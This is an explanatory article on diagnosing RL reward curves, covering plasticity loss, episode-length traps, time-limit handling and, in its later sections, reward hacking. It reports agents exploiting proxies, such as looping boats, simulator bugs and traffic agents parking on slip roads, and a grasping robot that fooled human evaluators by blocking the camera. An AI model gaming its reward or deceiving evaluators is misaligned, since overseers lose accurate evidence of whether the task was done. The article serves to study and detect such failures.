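Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to fit new data as training goes on. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity with a small test during training. They gave the network new targets, equal to its current predictions plus random offsets, and trained it on them for a fixed number of steps. If the error was L₀ before these steps and L₁ after, plasticity is (L₀ − L₁)/L₀, the share of the error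 that these steps removed.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained simulated robots on three movement tasks with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. On a four-legged running task, most runs that finished no better than a random policy had lost nearly all their plasticity. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved the final scores on the two harder tasks, and the overall advantage of resets grew with the observation noise. Resets did not improve scores on the easiest task, where more plastic networks tended to score slightly lower.

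Most of the loss of plasticity occurred early in training, so the problem may not be limited to very long runs. In the hardest setting, the main problem was runaway growth in the network's estimates of future reward, which Bordne and Biedenkapp distinguish from a gradual loss of plasticity. A low score on the plasticity test is therefore a reason to try resets, but it doesn't prove that loss of plasticity made the curve flat. The study covers only three tasks, with five seeds for each configuration.

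Researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms from theory and tries to correct one, weakening gradients, by reweighting training samples. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) see no consensus in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* and note that many proposed causes have counterexamples. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradients in PPO with continuous actions grow without limit as the random spread of the agent's actions shrinks to zero. In that setting, the end of exploration may itself cause the symptoms of lost plasticity. Large gradients alongside a flat reward curve, as in the spaceship game, could therefore come from oversized updates or from collapsed exploration.

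*AltNet* (2025) uses the agent's performance as a stand-in for plasticity because the cause is unknown. This may be reasonable for comparing remedies, but it is circular as a diagnosis, because the flat curve would itself be the evidence for the loss of plasticity that is meant to explain it.

### Ceilings that many policies reach

The original gridworld has several eight-step routes to the goal that all earn 9.3, so an agent can switch between them without changing the curve. The ties are more serious in the undiscounted maze, where slow and fast agents earn the same return. Once an agent reaches a maximum like this, it cannot earn a higher return, but the designer may still prefer some of the tied policies to others. Longer training and more seeds will not show which one the agent has learned, so somebody has to watch its episodes or record the property that matters, such as the number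 of steps.

### Checks, in order

The easiest check is to run a policy that acts at random. If the trained agent scores no better, it has learned nothing that the reward measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends checking whether a random policy ever earns a positive reward. If it never does, a curve that is flat at zero probably means that exploration has failed. The textbook suggests comparing the delay before the reward with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter. This is 20 steps for γ = 0.95, so the goal in Jueng's grid is well within range. Beating a random policy rules out only complete failure. Even the agent stuck at the pit that gives a reward of 5 would probably do so, since it wastes no steps on the way.

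Next, the engineer should compare the agent's return with that of a scripted policy or a human player. In Jueng's grid, a script that moves right four times and then down four times earns 9.3, so a single episode proves that the agent with 4.7 has not found the best return. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a language model that learned to answer questions by searching. The model was rewarded only for correct final answers, and its score levelled off below that of a smaller published system. The paper's explanation is that such a reward gives no guidance on the steps in between, but the comparison shows only that a better score was possible. If the reference policy scores lower than the agent, a better return may still be possible, because the person or the script may be bad at the task.

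With a random score and a reference score, the engineer can put the agent on a common scale:

Normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the reference. Bordne and Biedenkapp did not know the optimum, so they used the best configuration they had trained as the reference. Scores above 1 could therefore be possible on their scale.

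If the environment is small and fully known, value iteration can compute the optimal policy by repeatedly updating the value of every state from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing. Designers can then compare an agent's reward with the optimal policy's reward to decide what to fix. Of Jueng's two pit agents, the one that earns 4.7 falls short of the optimum, so its training needs to improve. The other earns 19.7, which matches the optimum, so if the designer wanted it to reach the goal, the reward function needs to change.

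When nobody can compute the optimum, the next step is to restart training with more exploration. If a new run finds a higher return, the old policy was not the best available. In Jueng's grid, an agent that always moves at random would reach the goal equally often whatever the rewards at the pits. With the original rewards, 600 episodes of random movement were enough for Q-learning to find the best route, so restarting this way would probably expose the failure at the pit with a reward of 5. As before, the comparison should use frozen policies with exploration turned off.

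Better behaviour may still exist even if more exploration doesn't help. *POPE* (2026), a study of language models learning to solve hard reasoning problems, tried a bonus for randomness and looser limits on policy updates. Both made the model's output more random, but neither made many more problems solvable. Sometimes the extra exploration never reaches the environment. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook warns that a safety filter can turn many proposed actions into the same safe one, so the engineer should log both the proposed and the executed actions.

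Training longer on several seeds can reveal slow learning or an unlucky run, but not an exploration failure that every seed shares, as in Jueng's grid. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses automatic warnings to help a language model revise reward functions. One warning flags a possible local optimum when the success rate has improved by less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes, but the paper cautions that this rule needs longer runs before anyone can draw conclusions about causes. To test for loss of plasticity, the engineer can train a fresh network on the old network's stored experience. If the fresh network does better, the old one is probably part of the reason the curve is flat.

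Finally, the engineer should split the returns by starting state, and by level or opponent if there are several. An average of 0.5 can mean that the agent succeeds half the time from every starting state, or always from some and never from others. If some groups stall while others improve, and the stalled groups start improving later, ray interference is a likely cause. Schaul and colleagues advise looking at individual runs, since averaging many runs smooths the plateaus away, and then testing the diagnosis by changing the network or by training on data that depend less on the current policy. If a group stays at zero, exploration may have failed there, or the task may be impossible. Some of the random Kinetix tasks have no solution, which is why Beukman and colleagues could plot only an approximate optimum for them.

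An upper bound on the return can help when the optimum is unknown. In the original grid, the goal is eight moves away even if walls and pits are ignored, so no policy can earn more than 9.3. If the agent's return is close to such a bound, little improvement is possible. If it is far below, the bound may be well above the optimum or the agent may be stuck. If the other checks have found nothing better either, the engineer can conclude only that the best return is at least as high as the one she has measured.

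## Checking whether episode length tracks the task

Training software usually logs the average number of steps per episode next to the average reward, and the length curve can help explain the reward curve. In the undiscounted maze, for example, it distinguishes fast agents from slow ones. But length is easy to misread because its meaning depends on what ends an episode and what the agent gains or loses at each step.

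### When length is a fair sign

Length measures success directly when the task is to keep going, as in CartPole, where length and return are the same number. Most tasks can end in more than one way:

| Task | Short episode | Long episode |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Failure | Success |
| Reaching a goal in a maze with pits | Quick success, or a fall into a pit | Slow success, or an agent that is lost or stalling |
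| Playing chess | Quick win or quick loss | Close game, or players who cannot finish it |
| Treating a hospital patient | Quick recovery or early death | Slow recovery, or a patient who stays ill |

In walking tasks, episode length only partly tracks the task. Simulated robots usually earn a bonus for every time step they stay upright, as well as a reward for moving forward. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control a one-legged robot called Hopper. One agent learned to stand in place and collect the bonus, so its long episodes didn't show that it could hop.

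Staying upright can account for a large part of the score. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave a Hopper agent the same positive reward at every step. The agent reached a score of about 1,000 on the real task, a third of the expert's. A robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would score roughly the same, at 1 point per step.

The MATLAB Central user whose training stopped early saw a similar mismatch. The agent had apparently met its length target with a reward far below what the user wanted.

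### When delaying pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent earns b for every step and a further R for finishing the task at step T. A time limit cuts the episode off at step H. Without discounting, the returns are:

Finish at step T: bT + R

Never finish: bH

Never finishing pays more when bH > bT + R, which rearranges to

R < b(H − T)

With b = 1, R = 100, T = 100 and H = 500, an agent earns 200 for finishing the task and 500 for never finishing. An agent that learns to stall will therefore have a higher reward curve than one that does the task. Its episodes will also be longer, so an engineer who takes longer episodes as a sign of success will be misled by both the reward and length curves.

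Raising R only partly solves the problem. With R = 450, finishing at step 100 earns 550, which beats the 500 for never finishing. But an agent that waits until the last step to finish earns 950. Without discounting, finishing as late as possible earns the most reward whenever b is positive. Setting b to zero or making it slightly negative removes the incentive to delay.

Discounting weakens the incentive to stall. Finishing one step later adds one more per-step reward b but multiplies the completion reward R by the discount factor γ, so the delay increases the discounted return only if R < bγ/(1 − γ). With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 99, and an agent with R = 100 does slightly better by finishing at once. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is 999, and the same agent does better by stalling. In both cases, an undiscounted log would show a higher reward for stalling (500) than for finishing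 at once (200).

Tom Murphy's playfun, a 2013 program that plays Nintendo games, placed pieces badly in Tetris, then paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. A paused game can last forever, so its length is no evidence of skill. Playfun uses search rather than reinforcement learning. It looks for button presses that increase certain numbers in the console's memory, which were selected because they tended to rise while a person played.

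Murphy also found that the program often counted waiting as progress, because some of the numbers were frame counters or tracked the position in the music. These rose with time whatever the player did, so they had much the same effect as a small, unintended reward b for each step. At times every candidate plan consisted of pressing no buttons, and Murphy had to limit how much weight a single sequence could get.

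An agent can also stall while it keeps moving. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start, collecting more reward with each one. Long episodes were good evidence that the agent could balance, but no evidence that it could reach the goal.

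### When failing early pays more than trying

Designers often charge a cost for each step to make an agent hurry, but this can also make it give up. Suppose each step costs c, and a serious attempt takes T steps and succeeds with probability p. Success earns R and failure costs F. The agent can also fail deliberately at an early step k. The expected returns are:

Try: −cT + pR − (1 − p)F

Fail at once: −ck − F

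Failing at once pays more when

c(T − k) > p(R + F)

The left side is the total step penalty the agent avoids by failing early. The right side is the probability of success times the difference in final reward between succeeding and failing. With c = 1, T = 100, k = 5 and R = F = 50, the left side is 95 and the right side is 100p. At p = 0.5, trying gives an average return of −100 and failing at once gives −55, so the agent quits. At p = 1, trying gives −50, so it would try.

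An agent that always succeeds is therefore better off trying, but a beginner may never reach that level. If practice raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, trying would average −70, which is still worse than quitting, and trying is better only when p exceeds 0.95. Once the agent has learned to fail at step 5, it gets almost no experience of the later steps, so p is unlikely to rise. The average reward climbs from −100 to −55 and levels off, while the average length falls from 100 to 5. An engineer who expects a skilled agent to be fast could easily mistake this for success.

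A larger failure penalty lowers the skill an agent needs before trying is worthwhile. With F = 150, the agent should try whenever p exceeds 0.475. But if the penalty is too large, stalling can score better than trying. With F = 400, p = 0.5 and a time limit of 200 steps, trying averages −275, while an agent that can wait safely until the limit gets −200. Another common approach, which Pardo and colleagues mention, is to start training near the goal and gradually move the starting point back. If the goal is only 20 steps away and the penalty is the original 50, the agent should try whenever p exceeds 0.15.

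Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe a related problem in the Atari game Road Runner, where the player collects points while escaping a coyote. Agents learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes them repeat part of that level. The repeat earns them more points than Level 2, which takes a long time to master. An agent that keeps returning to Level 1 gets little of the practice it needs to improve. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

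Episode length would not reveal the trick, since good play could also produce the extra steps. The engineer would need to log the level reached and the number of deaths. She should also check what the software counts as an episode. When Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on Space Invaders, they ended the episode at each lost life, although the game continued, so the logged length was the length of one life.

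### Implausibly long episodes in a hospital simulator

Episode length can be a useful warning even when the reward does not depend on it. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a simulator built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At each four-hour step, the agent chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It earns 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the average return is the survival rate.

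The standard version allows a treatment only if doctors gave it more than 20 times to patients in the same state. Choudhary and colleagues also built a variant that lowered the requirement to more than five times.

| | Survival | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 77% | 13.3 |
| Doctors' estimated policy, in the variant | 77% | 9.8 |
| Best policy, standard version | 88% | 11.0 |
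| Best policy, variant | 96% | 24.8 |

The best policy in the variant kept patients in treatment for about four days, compared with just over two in the records. The gap was larger within the simulator, where the policy's episodes lasted two and a half times as long as those under the doctors' estimated policy. PPO reached 95% survival in the variant, so its reward curve alone would have looked like a clear success.

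Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the agents exploited rare treatments that happened to go well in the records. Suppose a treatment carries a 10% risk of death within four hours. The probability that six recorded uses include no such death is 0.9⁶, or 53%, compared with 11% for 21 uses. If the records contain no deaths at that step, the treatment has no immediate risk in the simulator, and a policy can use it to keep simulated patients alive longer than it could keep real ones.

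To test their explanation, they removed allowed treatments at random and measured the best policies again. The results varied more in the variant than in the standard version, as we would expect if the variant's policy depended on a few lucky treatments. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

The circling bicycle earned a bonus for approaching the goal but paid no matching charge for moving away. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′ and earns an ordinary reward r, its shaped reward is

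r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) to the return. The second step subtracts Φ(s₁), which the return discounts by γ, so the two terms cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for a path of T steps with original return G:

G′ = G + γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. An agent that circles ten times on its bicycle on the way to the goal therefore gets the same total bonus as one that rides straight there from the same start.

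*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that finite training episodes may end in states with any potential, which can change the best policy. If the potential rises from 0 at the start to 100 at the goal, with no discounting, an agent that crashes at a potential of 99 would keep a bonus of 99. Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state restores the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, although the paper deliberately gives up this guarantee to speed up learning.

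The classical proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that current systems often revise their guidance during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that researchers devised a way to turn any ordinary reward into a potential that depends on time and action, and that later work showed this conversion could change the best policy. The later work proposed shrinking the bonus during training so that it no longer affects the best policy by the end.

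Potential-based shaping cannot fix a bad original reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this kind of shaping leaves the order of returns unchanged for all policies. If stalling earns 500 and finishing earns 200 under the original reward, stalling will still earn more after shaping.

A shaped reward can also distort the logs. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and γ = 0.99. A bicycle standing still 10 metres from the goal gets a bonus of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. With discounting, these bonuses never total more than 10, which is also the total for riding to the goal. But if the log adds up the bonuses without discounting, they total 50 after 500 steps of standing still, and only 10.45 for a bicycle that rides straight to the goal at one metre per step. The engineer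 should therefore plot the original reward without the bonus.

### Telling truncation from termination

How an algorithm should treat a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. In their simplest example, jumping earns a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap, where it receives -1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, which an agent cannot learn if it has no way to tell the time.

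In one experiment, a Hopper agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to dive forward just before the 300-step limit. This maximises the distance covered, but the robot would fall if the episode continued. Because its episodes run to full length, someone who wanted a robot that keeps going could not detect the problem from episode length.

Often the limit exists only to give the agent varied practice, and the task itself has no deadline. The algorithm should then treat the cut-off as an interruption. Many algorithms, like Q-learning, move their value estimates towards a target, which should depend on how the episode ended:

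If the task ended the episode: target = r

Otherwise, including at a time limit: target = r + γ × estimated value of the next state

Using the estimate of the next state in this way is called bootstrapping. Suppose an agent can balance a pole forever, earning 1 per step with γ = 0.99, so its position is worth 100. If the software wrongly treats the time limit as a termination, the target at the last step is 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The same upright pole then gets very different targets depending on whether time has run out, and the estimate settles somewhere between them.

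These contradictory targets may also flatten the reward curve. Pardo and colleagues found that standard agents often kept pace with agents that knew the remaining time, then levelled off. They explain that as agents improve, they reach the time limit more often and so meet more of these targets.

Bootstrapping correctly at time limits can have large effects. With it, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this method increased a simulated legged robot's total reward by about 10% to 20%. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, especially for robots that often reached the limit. It adds that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits, so two published curves for the same robot may not be comparable.

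Bootstrapping needs a reliable value estimate for the state where the episode stopped. If episodes are short and always start in the same state, the agent may never explore enough to learn one, so Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting state. Handling the time limit correctly also doesn't remove the incentive to stall, because the agent learns as if it could go on collecting b after step H.

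### Learned rewards that favour long or short episodes

A reward learned from data can have a built-in bias toward long or short episodes. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's. The discriminator's output, D, is high when an action looks like the expert's, and a formula converts D into the agent's reward.

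Kostrikov and colleagues show that the choice of reward formula can favor longer or shorter episodes even if the discriminator has learned nothing. The software implicitly gives a reward of zero after an episode ends. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the agent gains from every extra step, whereas log(D) is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode early.

In one of their examples, the expert reaches a goal in two steps. A fully trained discriminator gives rewards of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the second, and almost nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, an agent that copies the expert exactly gets a return of 0.77, but one that steps forward, back and forward again before finishing gets 1.06.

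Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that the discriminator can also assess whether the expert would have ended it. They tested this on robot-arm tasks where speed mattered. With the positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but with the correction it quickly learned to imitate people. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this method does not handle tasks with several kinds of ending, only some of which complete the task.

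### Recording why each episode ended

The engineer can avoid much of this confusion by logging why each episode ended: success, a specific known kind of failure, or the time limit. She can then look at length separately for each reason. Suppose a maze agent's average episode length falls from 200 steps to 60. The agent may now be reaching the goal in 60 steps every time. But the average would also be 60 if three episodes in four ended in a pit after 10 steps and the fourth reached the goal after 210.

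In a task with a goal, if reward rises while more episodes reach the time limit, the agent may be stalling. If more episodes end in early failure as reward rises, quitting may earn more reward than attempting the task. The circling bicycle's episodes would have ended at the time limit, if the simulation had one.

Labels can reveal only the problems that someone thought to label. In the sepsis variant, nearly every episode was recorded as a survival, and the warning came from comparing episode lengths with those of real patients. The engineer should therefore compare lengths with a human or scripted reference if she has one, and watch some of the longest and shortest episodes under each label, including success.

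## How agents raise average reward without doing the task

Stalling and quitting early both exploit the length of an episode. Agents have also found ways to score well that may not show up in episode length. In each case, the average reward rises because the agent gets better at something the designers did not want.

Researchers often call the training reward a proxy, because it stands in for a true reward that would rank behaviour exactly as the designers intend. The designers may be unable to write down the true reward, or it may be impractical to measure at every step.

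### Collecting points that come back

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score by researchers who assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

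According to OpenAI, a boat could not have reached this score by completing the course in the normal way. Circling was therefore the better policy under the reward, as was walking into the pit for a reward of 20 in the gridworld.

The post compares scores and shows no learning curve. Comparing an agent's score with human scores is usually a sensible way to check a plateau, but here it would have led an engineer to conclude that the agent had mastered the game. Counting the races it finished would have immediately shown her that it hadn't.

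### Exploiting a bug in the simulator

Simulators contain programming errors, and training can find them efficiently. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played one game with each, and moved the network towards the 50 copies with the highest scores. This method differs from the learning algorithms described so far, but it also selects only for score.

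In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one network finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit.

The trick did not always work, and 22 of 30 test games with the same network gave a low score. The mean was 263,242 and the standard deviation 433,050, so the mean is a poor guide to the score of any single game. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

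During training, the researchers tested each new version of the network on only two games. If the bug had worked equally often in these tests, it would have worked in neither game 54% of the time, and the unsmoothed curve would have jumped between ordinary and enormous scores. An engineer who sees such jumps, or a standard deviation larger than the mean, should watch the highest-scoring episodes.

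The same method also found a loop in Q*bert that didn't depend on a bug. The agent waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the kill gave enough points to earn another, so it kept repeating the trick and ignored the rest of the level. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to collect points or complete levels.

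### Fooling the evaluator

When designers can't write a formula for a task, they can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour, train a network to predict those judgements, and use the predictions as the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was trained this way to grasp objects. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

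If the evaluators are fooled, the predicted reward rises just as it would if the robot had learned to grasp. Asking more people would not help if they all watched through the same camera. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. A sensor that detects whether the object has left the table would be a more independent check, because the agent could not satisfy it by blocking the view.

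### Serving a side reward

Some reward functions give points for other things as well as the intended goal. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. She earns points for reaching the joey, but also for punching enemies and collecting fruit (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents stayed on the bottom floor and fought monkeys.

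Delfosse and colleagues corrected this with agents that choose their actions from a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between two characters. A person can delete irrelevant items from the list or build extra rewards from the relevant ones. Agents guided this way completed the level in 100% of tests of the intended goal. This worked because somebody already knew that the agent should head for the joey and measured separately from the score whether it got there.

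### Nine imperfect rewards in four simulators

These cases came to light one at a time, usually because somebody watched the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem systematically, in what may have been the first peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulators, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a true reward that they had also written. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

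- Misweighting: the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong importance, for example by charging too little for hard acceleration.
- Ontological error: the reward uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed in place of travel time.
- Scope error: the reward measures only part of the area or period that matters, such as the road near one junction.

The table shows whether the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and whether it fell suddenly.

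| Simulator | Flaw in the training reward | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of travel time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
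| Pandemic policy | Charges too little for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Charges too little for jerky movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Charges for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, an agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road and earns reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

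An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars on a two-kilometre stretch drive at 18 metres per second and another car merges at 15. The average speed is 17.9 metres per second and the average journey takes 112 seconds. If the merging car stops instead, the others speed up to 20 and the average speed rises to 19.0, even counting the stationary car as zero. But once the stopped car's journey exceeds about six minutes, the average journey takes longer than if it had merged.

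Two of the other failures are more debatable. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. A patient who can easily afford insulin might still prefer this treatment.

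Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. As networks grew, the training reward generally rose, while in the harmful cases the true reward fell. Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane over a river. When the penalty for jerky movement was too small, both rewards improved at first, then the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising. The table lists this flaw as harmless, apparently because larger networks did not make it worse.

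An agent's true reward can fall while its training reward stays about the same, as happened in two further experiments. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly.

The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, are a problem for anyone who tests a reward on a small agent before training a large one. Little in the small traffic agents' behavior suggested that a larger agent would park its cars. Pan and colleagues therefore also tried to build automatic detectors for such policies.

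A high correlation between the two rewards did not prevent reward hacking either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes, for agents early in training and for fully trained ones. It was lower after training but usually still clearly positive, even where reward hacking occurred. Of the cases they tested, only the reward for average speed correlated negatively with the true reward.

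Pan and colleagues chose which flaws to put in the nine reward functions, so the five that proved harmful can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. The networks and algorithms also date from 2022 or earlier. The experiments do show that a more capable agent can do worse on the intended goal when trained on the same reward function.

### When a small error gives the worst result

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed an example in which a small error in the reward leads to the worst possible result. Slightly wrong rewards may still usually be safe, since only one of Pan and colleagues' four misweightings did harm as networks grew.

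Their environment has three states. The agent waits in a common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent moves to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of M, and then return to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, so its average true reward per step is (100 − 1)/102, or 0.97. Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving a reward of 5 for being in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. The cycle now averages (100 + 5)/102, or 1.03, per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 5 per step. That agent's true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

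The example depends on the agent seldom being able to revisit the goal but easily being able to stay in a state that is valuable only because it leads there. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem, because without discounting it adds no reward for staying in the same state.

Marklund and colleagues also show how a reward learned from human choices can contain this error. In the standard method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learned reward is fitted to the formula

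Probability of choosing clip A = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips. If they also favour the clip that ends in a more promising position, the learned reward pays for being in promising positions. In the three-state example, the agent then stays in the intermediate state, although nobody has tricked the evaluators. The proofs of severe harm cover only this example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work.

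### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Ties do not count.

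In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 under the true reward. The table compares three cleaning plans under two proxy rewards.

| Plan | Proxy that pays for the attic | Proxy that pays for the attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All three rooms | 1 | 2 | 3 |

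The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses their true order. The two-room proxy never reverses the true order of any two of the eight combinations of rooms. It leaves out the kitchen, but cleaning the kitchen alone is never worth more than cleaning either room the proxy rewards.

This proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. If the robot always cleans the attic and, with probability 0.1, also cleans the other two rooms, its expected proxy return is 1.1 and its expected true return is 1.2. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen has a lower proxy return, 1, but a higher true return, 2, so allowing random behavior makes the pair of rewards hackable.

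Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment where the agent may use any random policy, a proxy reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each reward therefore defines the direction in the space of visit frequencies that increases the return fastest. If two rewards point in different directions, some third direction raises one return and lowers the other. If policies can choose actions randomly, the agent can always take a small enough step in that third direction.

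The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. Since most agents explore at random, a designer should assume that any reward is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

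### Why many hackable rewards still work

Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward covers almost every imperfect reward, so a designer cannot use it to identify which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

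The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so a pair of rewards is hackable even if the switch does very little harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions could exclude small losses or account for how likely training is to reach the bad policy.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise a related complaint about theoretical work that compares agents with the best possible policy, since an agent can fall well short of that policy and still be useful. They propose first comparing the agent with a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. An agent that does worse than the baseline does harm, but the harm isn't necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

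They therefore add a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose a city's road network is worth 100 without the agent and 0 at this lower point. An agent that reduces its value to 95 has done some damage, while one that reduces it to 10 has undone most of what people had built.

The baseline is useful because it is often easier to measure than the optimum. For the traffic agent, an engineer could run the simulator with only human drivers and compare average journey times. If journeys are shorter on average with the agent, its imperfect reward has still trained a useful agent.

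### Why a proxy first helps and then hurts

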